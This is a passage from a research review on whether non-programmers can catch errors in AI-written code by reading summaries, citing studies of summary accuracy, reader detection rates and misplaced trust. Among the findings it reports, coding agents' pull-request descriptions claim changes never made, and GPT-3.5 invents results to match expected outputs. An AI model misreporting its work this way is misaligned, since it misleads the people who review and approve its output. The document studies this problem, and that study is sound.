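| Includes funds at exactly 1% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns at most ten funds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
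| Puts the highest ratio first | Implied | Yes | Vague | Yes |
| Approximate length | 21 words | 56 words | 19 words | 60 words |

The short description does as well as the rule-based text here and is much more pleasant to read. But it mentions the missing figures only because the writer chose to include them. Another description could omit them and still sound complete. The rule-based text has to include them because the code contains an "if". In that text, a model would word only the sorting step, since the code sorts by a small formula (`lambda item: item[1]`) that fixed rules translate poorly.

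None of the four texts mentions that the program will crash if a fund's net assets are zero, because no line of the code handles that case. They also don't state whether both amounts are in dollars. A reader can find such problems only by thinking about what the program should have included.

### Length, jargon, ambiguity and editing

| Form | Length | Vocabulary | Main source of ambiguity | How the reader changes it |
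|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free explanation | Often longer than the code | Many programming terms | The model's wording | Replies in the chat |
| Restated request | One sentence | Close to the user's own | Several conditions in one sentence | Replies in the chat |
| Short description | One paragraph | Mostly plain, with some technical terms | The model's wording | Replies in the chat |
| STEPS | One line per clause | Database terms such as "records" | Combinations of "and" and "or" | Edits, adds or deletes steps |
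| Grounded abstraction matching | A few lines | Column names and stock phrases | The model may read the text differently | Edits, adds or deletes steps |
| Outline | About half the code's length in one example | Developers' terms | Missing details | Edits the outline |
| Adjustable summary | The reader chooses | Developers' terms | Depends on the level of detail | Edits the text or states a goal |
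| Verifiable literate programming | Close to the code's length, but folded | Variable names and symbols | The model's verb phrases | Confirms, rewrites or comments on marked lines |

Text produced by fixed rules can still be ambiguous. The published phrase list for STEPS has no entry for brackets, so a condition such as "a and (b or c)" could lose its grouping. REMIT's designers solved this problem with indentation in 1986. The example condition from Yuan and colleagues keeps its brackets, which is clearer for readers used to them.

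Variable names matter more in the rule-based forms. A model that writes freely can infer that a variable called `x` holds a fund's net assets and describe it that way, but a rule that copies names would leave the reader with `x`. Worse, if the code stored total assets under the name `net_assets`, the rule would repeat the misleading name in an otherwise exact translation. The reader could catch the error only by finding the line where the program first fetched the figure.

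## Whether the summary shows the error

A summary can describe the code accurately and still not show the error. Suppose the office worker asks for one fund's ratio of gross commission to net assets, but the program divides the fund's total purchases by its net assets. A model might summarise the program as "It finds the fund's latest filing, reads two figures from it and returns their ratio." That is true, but it would also be true of the correct program, so the worker can't tell which one they are about to run.

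This summary is faithful, meaning that it describes only what the code does, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the program is wrong. To reveal an error, a summary needs at least one detail that is true of the faulty program and false of the program the user wanted, such as "divides total purchases by net assets." Adding a detail that is true of both programs, such as how they round the result, wouldn't stop the worker from approving the faulty one.

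### Accurate explanations of wrong programs

Yan and colleagues checked whether IntelliExplain's explanations were precise (matched the code) and discriminative (revealed the code's errors). For their user study, they had picked 10 database questions and 10 Python problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong at the first attempt. All 20 first explanations matched the code, but only 5 of the 10 restated database questions and 7 of the 10 Python descriptions revealed the error.

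Because these samples were small, the researchers repeated the check on a larger set. GPT-3.5 attempted 1,034 database questions and 500 Python problems, from which they collected 214 wrong queries and 140 wrong programs. They had the model explain these and inspected 30 explanations of each type. One database explanation didn't match its query. The other 59 explanations were accurate, but only 15 of the 29 for database queries (51.7%) and 20 of the 30 for Python programs (66.7%) revealed the error.

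These explanations were nearly always accurate, but about half of the wrong queries came with an accurate description that gave the user no way to catch the mistake. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the brevity of the restated questions. The Python descriptions also left out more of the logic as the programs became more complex. Those programs solved entry-level problems, so a description of a longer office workflow would probably leave out even more.

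Some errors were easy to see. One exercise was to find the last digit of one factorial divided by another. The factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. According to the description, the program took the last digit of each factorial and worked with those two digits. Someone who remembers school arithmetic could see that the program never divided one factorial by the other.

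Another example is more debatable. The request was to "find the kth element in the given array" (an array is a list of items). The program sorted the list first, and the description said so. Yan and colleagues count this as revealing the error, because the list should have stayed in its original order. But "kth element" could also mean the kth smallest, and a user who wasn't sure what the exercise wanted might read about the sorting and approve it. The researchers' percentages show how often the description revealed the error to someone who knew the right answer. A user who didn't know it would presumably find fewer errors.

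### How many bugs a detailed text can show

Yuan and colleagues translated the faulty programs from their BigCodeBench-Hard study into the detailed, mostly rule-based text used in their verifiable literate programming system. They then labelled each bug by whether someone who doesn't know Python could recognise it in the text. They judged 156 of the 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash (82%) and 169 of the 203 from Claude Opus 4.7 (83%) recognisable. For 86% to 91% of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to recognise the bug.

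These figures are higher than IntelliExplain's, as expected from a text that can't skip a condition. But the gap between 83% and 52% doesn't measure the advantage of fixed rules, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Yuan and colleagues counted bugs while Yan and colleagues counted programs.

The other 35 and 34 bugs were the ones specific to Python. A layperson can read an exact record of a function call in the text without learning that the function also changes the original data.

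For lay readers, 82% and 83% are upper bounds. The two experienced programmers who labelled the bugs could see the task, the tests, the error message and the code as well as the text. They knew that every program had a bug, and often had a good idea of where it was. They had to decide whether the text contained the necessary information. An office worker has only the request and the text, and doesn't know whether the program has a bug.

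The difference matters most for underspecification, the largest source of the recognisable bugs. A line such as "If record.date is missing, skip to the next record" shows an error only to someone who wanted to keep those records. The programmers could look up what the tests required, but a user has to rely on knowing what they want, which is an advantage only if they have thought about missing dates.

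Some benchmark requirements would surprise any user. One task asked for a program that deletes certain JavaScript files and records their names in a log. The tests also required the program to use Python's logging module, which the task never mentioned. Yuan and colleagues cite this missed requirement as a failure that their system struggles to detect. A user who found the right names in the log would probably not call it a failure.

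### How a description departs from the code

When a model writes freely, it can also describe things that the program doesn't do. In *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024), Java experts checked 411 summaries that seven open models had written of real code, and found that 130 of them (32%) misdescribed something. Only about 3% of the 9,933 descriptions of variables, functions and other items were wrong, but a summary contains many such descriptions, and one mistake is enough to mislead. These models are old and mostly small, so 32% is a poor guide to current ones.

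Misleading names caused some of the errors. One function, `getJobID`, took a job's name and always returned −1. The model's summary described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's number. The code did neither, but the function's name makes that a reasonable guess. In another case, a model described the wrong input format because an old, disabled line of code mentioned it. Maharaj and colleagues attribute 13% of the errors to misleading names and 52% to complicated code, such as conditions with several parts.

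Summaries can also be wrong when the code depends on other code. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 summaries of 100 Python and Java functions that relied on code defined elsewhere. Of the errors they found, 35% misstated what the code did, often because the model had misinterpreted something the function depended on. Another 33% were additions that couldn't be confirmed from the code, such as an invented purpose. The rest mostly concerned names and types of data. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many summaries had one. When the researchers later built a test set, they had ChatGPT insert errors because ordinary summaries didn't contain enough of them.

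Those findings are relevant to workflows because a workflow consists largely of calls to functions whose code the model may never see. Without that code, the model relies mainly on the functions' names and short descriptions.

A model may also describe what the user asked for instead of what the code does. In the first study by Yan and colleagues, students using ordinary GPT-3.5 asked it to work through the code on an example in 31% of the database conversations and 39% of the Python ones. Its steps often didn't follow the code's logic, and it sometimes invented a final result to match the expected output when the code would have produced something else. Students who relied on these demonstrations were often misled and failed the task.

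Newer systems also write descriptions that don't match their code changes. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, LLM systems that edit software with some independence. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. The researchers classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the changes. Of these, 45% reported changes the agent hadn't made, another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained generic or unfinished text.

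Clear mismatches appeared to be rare, at 1.7% of pull requests, but the researchers found them with a crude score. It compared the description's length with the amount of code changed, the file types mentioned with those altered, and the wording with the type of task, so a description could get the logic entirely wrong and still pass. In a hand-labelled sample, the score caught only 55% of clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The mismatch rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Some mismatches may reflect unfinished work more than false description, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all.

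A model can also repeat a mistake from the code in the summary. This helps the user when the model has misread the request. FlowMind's model treated "February" in a fund's name as a date, and the user caught the error because the summary repeated it. But if a model treats a figure in thousands of dollars as dollars, both the code and the summary will use the wrong unit. The user then reads an accurate description of the intended calculation, even though the program does something different.

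### Changing the code to see if the summary changes

Altering code and asking a model to summarize it again can test whether the model describes the code in front of it. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes that affected what programs did, such as deleting a line, replacing "greater than" with "less than" or changing a number. They asked a model to explain the original and altered versions in plain English, in separate sessions. They compared the two summaries by hand, and the model passed if they could identify the change from the summaries.

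GPT-4's summaries showed a change in the code much less often when the program was more complex. In a first test with 324 altered versions of 12 programs, the change showed in 76.5% of the summaries for programs with a single function, 33.3% for programs with one class, 28.4% for programs with several classes, and 17.3% for programs with several classes that also ran several tasks at once. The position of the change made no clear difference.

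For a second test, the researchers took 50 short programs written by people and made three changes to each, one at a time. They gave the same 150 altered programs to GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 to summarize. The table gives the percentage of changes that showed in the summaries.

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A line deleted, repeated or moved | 46.0 | 76.0 |
| A comparison or calculation altered | 44.0 | 88.0 |
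| A fixed value or parameter altered | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| All changes | 49.3 | 85.3 |

The improvement is large, and later models may well do better. But GPT-5.2 missed 22 of 150 changes in programs that mostly had a single function, and the researchers didn't test it on the complex programs, where GPT-4 did worst. The weakest result was for changes to whole lines, which is a worry for workflows because a missing or misplaced step can be the entire error.

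Khatib and colleagues describe two ways GPT-4 failed. One was that some summaries were too general to include the altered part. For example, one function no longer returned its result in a situation where the rest of the program needed it. The summaries of both versions accurately described the function's purpose but not what it returned, so they didn't show the error.

In other cases, GPT-4 described what the original program did, although it had only the altered code. One program printed a list of customers and the money in their wallets. The researchers changed it to print the contents of their shopping carts but left the label "Wallet:" in place, and GPT-4 still described wallet balances. It also described a standard step in a well-known sorting method after they had deleted that step. It seems to have recognised a familiar type of program and described how such programs usually work.

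#### What a reader with one summary would see

The researchers knew what they had changed and could compare summaries of the original and altered programs. A person reviewing a workflow has no correct version to compare with its summary, so 85.3% overstates how often that person could notice a problem. In one example counted as a success for GPT-4, the altered program checked whether a list had more than two items instead of more than one. The summary accurately described the altered check, but without the original program's summary, only a reader who knew the sorting method would have a reason to object.

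Of the GPT-5.2 summaries that showed the change, more than 48% also pointed out the fault, with words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". That is about 41% of all 150 altered programs, which is probably closer to the share of summaries a layperson could use.

Even this result might not carry over to office work. The test programs solved competition-style programming problems that have standard methods, and many of the changes broke those methods in obvious ways. A workflow that leaves out funds with no figure for net assets doesn't break any standard method. It may be right for one user and wrong for another, and a model has no basis for calling it a bug unless the request specifies how to treat those funds.

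Only one researcher judged the summaries in the study's comparison of the two models, although two researchers had agreed on 96.6% of the cases in the first test. The study also used just one short prompt. A prompt that asked for every condition and exception might have produced better but longer summaries.

### Who should write the summary

None of these studies compares the three possible summary writers on the same faulty programs. The figures in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three.

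| Author | Main advantage | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the code | Can match the user's own wording | Describes what it meant the code to do | 59 of 60 IntelliExplain explanations were accurate, but the programs were short |
| A second model | Can work without the request or the first model's reasoning | Describes what such code usually does | 85.3% of changes showed in GPT-5.2's summaries of short programs |
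| A fixed translator | Can't skip a condition | Repeats misleading names and technical notation | Programmers could recognise 82% to 83% of bugs in the text |

Having the model that wrote the code also summarize it is the cheapest option, and IntelliExplain's results show that a model can describe its own mistakes accurately. How much context the model has also matters. IntelliExplain's Python prompt left out the user's request, but an ordinary chat includes the request and the model's earlier remarks, and the model can write a convincing summary from those alone. Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers more convincing, which is another reason not to judge a summary by how well it reads.

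A second model that receives only the code avoids this problem, but it lacks useful information, such as the fact that the user calls a "block" a fund's entry. It may also share the first model's tendencies, since both learned from similar code. When Khatib and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one example at each level of complexity, they saw the same kinds of failure as with GPT-4. This small test suggests that using another company's model isn't enough.

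The second model could instead check a summary that the first one wrote, but its accuracy depends heavily on how it checks. Maharaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Java summaries using F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.28 when simply asked to list the items that a summary described wrongly. The score rose to 0.73 when software picked out each named item and the model checked the sentences about it separately.

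Bae and colleagues had a model check each sentence for four kinds of error, giving it the relevant code from elsewhere in the project. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This beat the 13 other methods they tried but is too weak to replace a human check. The method also tests only whether a sentence is faithful to the code, so it would probably approve "reads two figures and returns their ratio", which is true.

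A fixed translator would do well in the altered-code test almost by design, because changing a "greater than" sign or a number changes the text, and deleting a line of code removes the corresponding text. The phrases that a model writes in the system by Yuan and colleagues are an exception. The reader still has to understand the result. In one of the tests by Khatib and colleagues, a function called `get_min` should have returned the first item in a list arranged so that the smallest item came first. The altered version returned the last item, but GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. A translator that copies Python's notation would print something like `return heap[-1]`, which is correct but means nothing to someone who doesn't know that −1 stands for the last item. "Returns the last item in the list" might have helped that person notice the error, but a translator can produce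 that sentence only if someone has written a rule for it.

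## What readers catch and what they miss

A reader who overlooks an error shown in a summary will approve the program without correcting it. Nguyen and colleagues tested the code for their students partly for this reason. They wanted to watch students revise their requests, and a student who accepted a wrong program would not have done so.

### Ten business readers

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, put ten people in much the same position as the office worker. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company and listed any shortcomings, including missing steps.

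An LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran the code for each analysis, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu reviewed every explanation by hand and corrected it where necessary, so that it described the code accurately and completely in terms a non-technical reader could follow. Inaccurate summaries therefore don't account for the flaws participants missed. Virk and Liu also excluded faults visible only in the code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

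The researchers tried hard to keep participants alert. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before they criticised it. They earned $8, and the three best performers received another $6. That bonus is a weak incentive for anyone who doesn't expect to win it.

One task was to choose the model that best predicts sales. According to the explanation, the program compared two standard methods, using 80% of the data to build each model and 20% to test it, and selected the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. The explanation defined this measure as the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, but a squared figure gives a marketing manager little idea of how far off the predictions were. Its square root, about 11,600, is closer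 to the size of a typical miss, but is still hard to judge without knowing the usual sales figures. The test also used the equivalent of only five or six weeks of data.

A marketing associate saw no obvious flaws in this method and called the comparison of two models productive. A chief marketing officer criticized the lack of data or illustrations, saying, "we're just supposed to trust the results."

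The ten readers didn't catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were caught by only one reader each, and some that could have led to a bad business decision went unnoticed. In several cases, readers found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied.

Altogether they found 79 flaws. That is about one for each explanation they read, if the total counts a flaw again whenever another person reported it. Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by content, and a flaw could belong to more than one category. Of those found, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required neither kind of knowledge. (These percentages fit a total of 54 better than 79, perhaps because they count each distinct flaw once.)

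People without technical training can evidently find some technical flaws. But 72.2% is a share of what the participants found, so it doesn't measure the proportion of technical flaws they caught.

Some of their objections were also mistaken. One participant thought the program should have used more data for testing than for building the models. Since every analysis had at least one flaw, the survey can't show how often the same people would have objected to a sound one.

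The setting may have made errors harder to catch than they would be at work. Participants judged answers to questions that Virk and Liu had written, about a company the participants didn't know. An office worker checking an answer to their own request has a clearer idea of what they meant, and might also know the data well enough to recognise an odd result. Virk and Liu accept that people could detect more errors in their usual surroundings.

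### Missing steps

Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Virk and Liu saw this pattern in the written answers but do not report how often participants caught each kind of error.

In the first task, the program had to create new variables that might help predict sales. No one named a variable it should have added. For example, it had ignored the delayed effect of marketing, although an advertisement seen this week may lead to a purchase next week.

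Another program looked for the causes of sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants didn't object. People in marketing know that holidays affect sales, but the explanation described a plausible statistical procedure. A reader who concentrated on following it had no particular reason to think of holidays.

Readers can catch a wrong step by comparing it with the request or with what they know, but to notice a missing step they have to think of it themselves. This is a worry for workflows because a program that doesn't check for duplicate invoices will still have a sensible summary of the steps it does take.

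Not everything the participants missed was an omission. In the third task, the program had to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only values within the range the company had already tried, and nobody objected. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. Whether it is a flaw is arguable, since the request specified "reasonable ranges" and a statistical model is less reliable outside the data used to build it, and some participants may have thought the limit was sensible.

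Evidence from medicine suggests that omissions aren't always harder to catch than factual errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors caught a quarter to a third of each. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, appears to describe the same study. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

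The rates could be equal because a doctor already knows what a reply to a particular patient should contain, so a missing warning stands out as much as a false statement. There may also have been too few planted errors to detect a modest difference. Either way, the doctors missed most errors of both kinds in a field they knew well.

Having a source to compare with seems to help readers find omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and treats that figure as an optimistic upper limit. Someone reviewing a workflow can compare it only with their own request, which may be a single sentence.

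A second LLM may not find the missing steps that a human reader overlooks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on 240 word lists, each with a known set of correct members. When the researchers added two wrong words to a list, the models caught them 71% to 86% of the time. When they removed two correct words, the models restored them only 10% to 15% of the time. The largest model in this test did slightly better with the missing words, but only by suggesting many that didn't belong. Workflows are very different from word lists, though, and a better-equipped reviewer might narrow the gap.

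### Clear steps and suggested alternatives

Virk and Liu considered two explanations for the missed flaws. The program's decisions may have been hard to find in paragraphs of text, or readers may have accepted each decision because they couldn't think of an alternative. The researchers tested both explanations in a second survey with 18 people who met the same criteria.

Each participant read four explanations divided into clear steps and four that also listed two plausible alternatives under each step. Nine people saw each version of each task. For the sales model, one alternative to mean squared error was R-squared, the percentage of the variation in sales that the model accounts for. The text described R-squared as more intuitive, which came close to pointing out the original flaw.

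The effect was clearest on a question about price. The program had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

| What participants read | Noticed that the program tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs, first survey | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

A reader could catch this error by comparing the range in the request with the single price in the explanation. Clear steps probably made the single price easier to spot. Adding alternatives meant readers had to get through technical material to find that line, and may have shifted their attention from what the program did to which statistical method it should have used.

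The numbers are so small that chance could explain the differences. If the alternatives had made no difference, a gap as wide as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would arise about 13% of the time, according to a standard exact test. Comparisons with the first survey are even looser, because the second used different people and newly generated answers. The price question was also the only case where Virk and Liu saw clear steps substantially improve detection of a flaw. With eight tasks and several flaws in each, one large difference could easily occur by chance.

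Alternatives had a mixed effect on the other tasks. Participants found more flaws without them on tasks 2, 4 and 8, where the alternatives were technical and the actual flaws were simpler. They found the most flaws with alternatives on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, by a large margin, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives shown. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have encouraged people to think harder about the whole analysis, but they describe this as early evidence and don't know how the effect works.

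Individuals reading the same text also differed in whether they recognised that an alternative was better than the program's choice. Neither their professional experience nor the time they spent explained the difference. A company therefore couldn't assume that its most senior marketing manager, or its slowest reader, would be the best person to approve a program.

### Programmers judging assertions

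A shorter text, such as a few assertions, might be easier to check. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. For instance, `assert ratio >= 0` would stop a program that divided a fund's commission by its net assets and got a negative answer. Someone who trusted a few such conditions wouldn't need to read the whole program. Yuan and colleagues use a similar idea in their system, which shows readers the properties that a complicated algorithm must satisfy.

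For this to work, people must be able to tell a right condition from a wrong one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each person worked through ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an LLM's assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was right.

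Participants accepted 73.9% of the right assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was right or whether they had judged it correctly. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, in order and without repeats. The wrong assertion about it looked reasonable, but it required any item that appeared twice in the first list to appear twice in the answer. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

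Suppose reviewers accepted 74% of correct programs and 51% of wrong ones, and one program in ten was wrong. About 7% of the programs they approved would be wrong. They would also reject about a quarter of the correct programs, and about five in six of their rejections would be mistaken. Real reviewers may do much better or worse, but when most programs are correct, even a moderate tendency to reject correct ones produces more mistaken rejections than valid ones.

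#### When an explanation leaves something out

Kaufman and colleagues also tested explanations in ordinary language. Most of the assertions came with a comment that described them exactly, added a requirement, left one out, or did both. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that comments would help, but comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Participants took longer with exact comments, at about 115 seconds compared with 94 seconds without a comment.

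Comments that left out a requirement may have made participants less accurate. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with these comments and 62.7% with no comments, but they were more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 compared with 3.99). The evidence for the increase in confidence is fairly strong (p = 0.005). The loss of accuracy is less certain, because accuracy was significantly lower only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons.

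An incomplete comment resembles the short, accurate summaries that fail to show an error, because it contains nothing false and is easier to read than a complete one. Leaving out a condition hides a possible error and, if the result on confidence holds for summaries of whole programs, also makes the reader more confident that there isn't one.

#### From programmers to laypeople

The findings apply to laypeople only indirectly. Kaufman and colleagues' participants read Python code with comments, so when a comment was vague, they could work out its meaning from the code. A layperson has only the text, which should make a vague description more dangerous. But laypeople don't have to untangle nested conditions in Python, which removes some of the difficulty. Office workers also judge a program against their own purpose, whereas these participants first had to understand the purpose of someone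 else's exercise.

Programming experience didn't predict accuracy among the 86 participants. All of them could already read code, so this result doesn't show that laypeople would do just as well.

How people reached their judgements may carry over better than the percentages. In a follow-up, ten other participants thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. They found this easier when they could match each part of an assertion with the description. One noticed this way that a requirement for whole numbers was missing. Participants made 7 of their 11 mistakes in the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition. The price question in Virk and Liu's survey also allowed part-by-part matching, and its flaw was among those their participants noticed most easily.

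### Explanations that people like

When a Python program fails, it prints an error message that beginners often can't understand. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) had an LLM rewrite these messages as either brief practical advice or a longer explanation with more background. Each of 103 people with some Python experience was given one faulty program with one version of its message and had three attempts to fix it.

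Participants rated the brief advice as clearer and less mentally demanding than the original message, but the improvement in their performance wasn't statistically significant. The published percentages imply that 21 of 35 people repaired the program with the original message, 25 of 35 with the brief advice and 24 of 33 with the longer explanation. Repair rates were higher with both rewritten messages, and a larger study might well confirm a benefit.

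Among the less skilled participants, the longer explanation did no better than the original message. Five of the 12 people who saw it succeeded, compared with 6 of 13 who saw the original and 7 of 13 who saw brief advice. One more success would have put the longer explanation ahead of the original, so these results are weak evidence about which style helps beginners. They do show why a high clarity rating can't replace testing what people can do.

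An older study of database queries shows a similar pattern. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people with varying knowledge of SQL tried to repair queries they knew were wrong. Half ranked a tool that explained each query in steps, with example results, as the most useful. Participants repaired 56% of queries correctly with that tool and 55% with no tool. Most found it helpful for locating an error, but half said it didn't help them fix one.

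#### Accepting wrong answers

An explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answer to each. The participants had enough background to follow an explanation but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and three of the groups appear here.

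| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Found the explanation helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | – |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

An argument in favour made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and they found this type most helpful. Only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. The improvement was small, about seven fewer wrong acceptances in roughly a hundred judgements, so it needs a larger test.

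The study concerns arguments about an answer, whereas a workflow summary describes what a program will do. Readers can check a description against their own purpose, while an argument is mostly meant to persuade them. But when an LLM writes the summary freely, it mixes description with argument. For example, "the program uses the latest filing to make sure the figures are current" both describes a step and defends it.

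Length may add to the effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right from wrong. People new to AI may be especially easy to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could change a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, those with no experience of AI followed it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was much smaller across all types of explanation (40.2% and 32.3%), so the first pair of figures may exaggerate it.

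Virk and Liu's survey showed that warning people about mistakes isn't enough by itself. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), which surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting a model, is consistent with this. Non-coders, novices and professionals all recognised the limits of generated code, but their ability to evaluate and verify it depended on experience.

Earlier research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An office worker who wants one ratio before a meeting may reasonably decide that reading 60 lines of precise English isn't worth the effort. Experiments that paid and warned their participants can't show how often this happens.

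### From misread words to hidden faults

Nobody has measured how well non-programmers catch each type of error in summaries of the same set of programs. The order below, from the errors readers are most likely to catch to those they can't catch at all, is based partly on the available results and partly on inference.

| Type of error | Example | Chance of catching it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread term | Treats "February" in a fund's name as a month | Good, if the reader knows the term | Inference from individual cases |
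| Wrong filter or value | Tries one price instead of a range | Fair to good | Data, from small or inconsistent studies |
| Omitted step | Ignores holidays when explaining peaks in sales | Poor | Data from one small survey; other fields give mixed results |
| Unsuitable method | Tests whether advertising and sales rise together in the same week, when the question is about later weeks | Poor and uneven | Data from one small survey |
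| Fault visible only in code | Uses a library function that alters the original data | None from the text alone | Follows from the definition |

**Misread terms** rank first because readers know what they meant. A person who typed a fund's name knows that "February" is part of it, and a person who asked how often New Orleans won the Super Bowl can see that "Host City" is the wrong column. But researchers chose to describe these two successes, and no study reports how many readers saw a misread term and approved it, so this ranking is an inference. It also assumes that the summary includes the term.

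For **wrong filters and values**, the best evidence from laypeople comes from the price question, with success rates between 4 of 9 and 8 of 9. The database study gives conflicting figures. It reports that participants did best with wrong values and wrong conditions, repairing about 60% of each, but its breakdown by the tool participants used puts both at about 33%, below most other types. These figures also measure whether people repaired a query they already knew was wrong, not whether they noticed the error. The more persuasive reason for this placing is that a filter usually occupies one line, which the reader can often match with a phrase in the request. If the request never mentioned the filter, the reader has no phrase to match and may mistake a line that drops funds with no net assets figure for routine cleanup.

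**Omitted steps** belong lower because Virk and Liu's participants missed them so often, even when a sales manager should have caught them. The medical results are a reason not to assume this always holds. A person who carries out a procedure every week, such as closing the monthly accounts, may have a mental checklist and notice at once that a step is missing, while someone asking a new question has no checklist to compare against. This distinction is an inference, as no study of generated programs has compared the two situations.

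It is unknown whether **unsuitable methods** are harder to catch than omitted steps. Virk and Liu's participants together found many technical flaws, but rarely the same ones, and the survey gives no catch rate for methods alone. In one task, the program had to find what drives sales growth over several weeks. It measured only whether each factor and sales rose and fell together, without allowing for a delay. A reader who understands the question might object that an advertisement can take weeks to work, but they would first have to realise that "correlation" in the explanation meant a measure that ignored the delay. Readers need less training to notice such a flaw when the text explains more clearly what the method can't do.

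**Faults visible only in code** rank last because readers can't find something the summary doesn't contain, even with more attention, higher pay or clearer formatting.

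## Pointing the reader to the doubtful parts

A summary that includes every condition in a program can be nearly as long as the program. If three or four lines out of several hundred are wrong, a reader who starts at the top will spend most of their time on correct lines and may have stopped concentrating before reaching a wrong one.

Telling people to be careful doesn't help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as an LLM's work, although people had written all of it. The developers looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review. Seeing the request that had supposedly produced the code was more useful, because they could compare the two. A related complaint in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) was that generated code doesn't show which parts were guesses, so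 a reviewer may have to check all of it closely.

A system can narrow the job by choosing which lines to ask about. The difficulty is choosing well.

### Why a model's own doubts are a poor guide

An LLM writes code one token at a time, and software can record the probability the model assigned to each token, so it is easy to highlight the improbable ones. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers who had to correct faulty programs, and found no benefit over plain code. One participant called the highlights "noise" and ignored them. A low probability often means only that the model had several good options, as when it names a variable, and a model can also assign a high probability to code that is wrong.

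The same programmers worked faster when the highlights marked tokens that people were likely to change. But the researchers predicted those changes by watching nine other people correct the same programs, and no such record exists for a newly generated workflow. Even these highlights left some programmers unsure what to do, because the colour didn't show whether to delete the token or add something.

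*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes similar trouble with highlights in a code review tool. Of 55 comments from users, 48 were negative. Some users complained that the tool highlighted routine code instead of the risky change. A highlight could even mark code that had led the model to rate the change as safe. People who comment are often the annoyed ones, so the ratio means little, but the complaints are specific enough to be useful.

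### From request to question

Verifiable literate programming looks for doubtful lines by comparing the program's text with the user's request. It then asks the user about each apparent difference.

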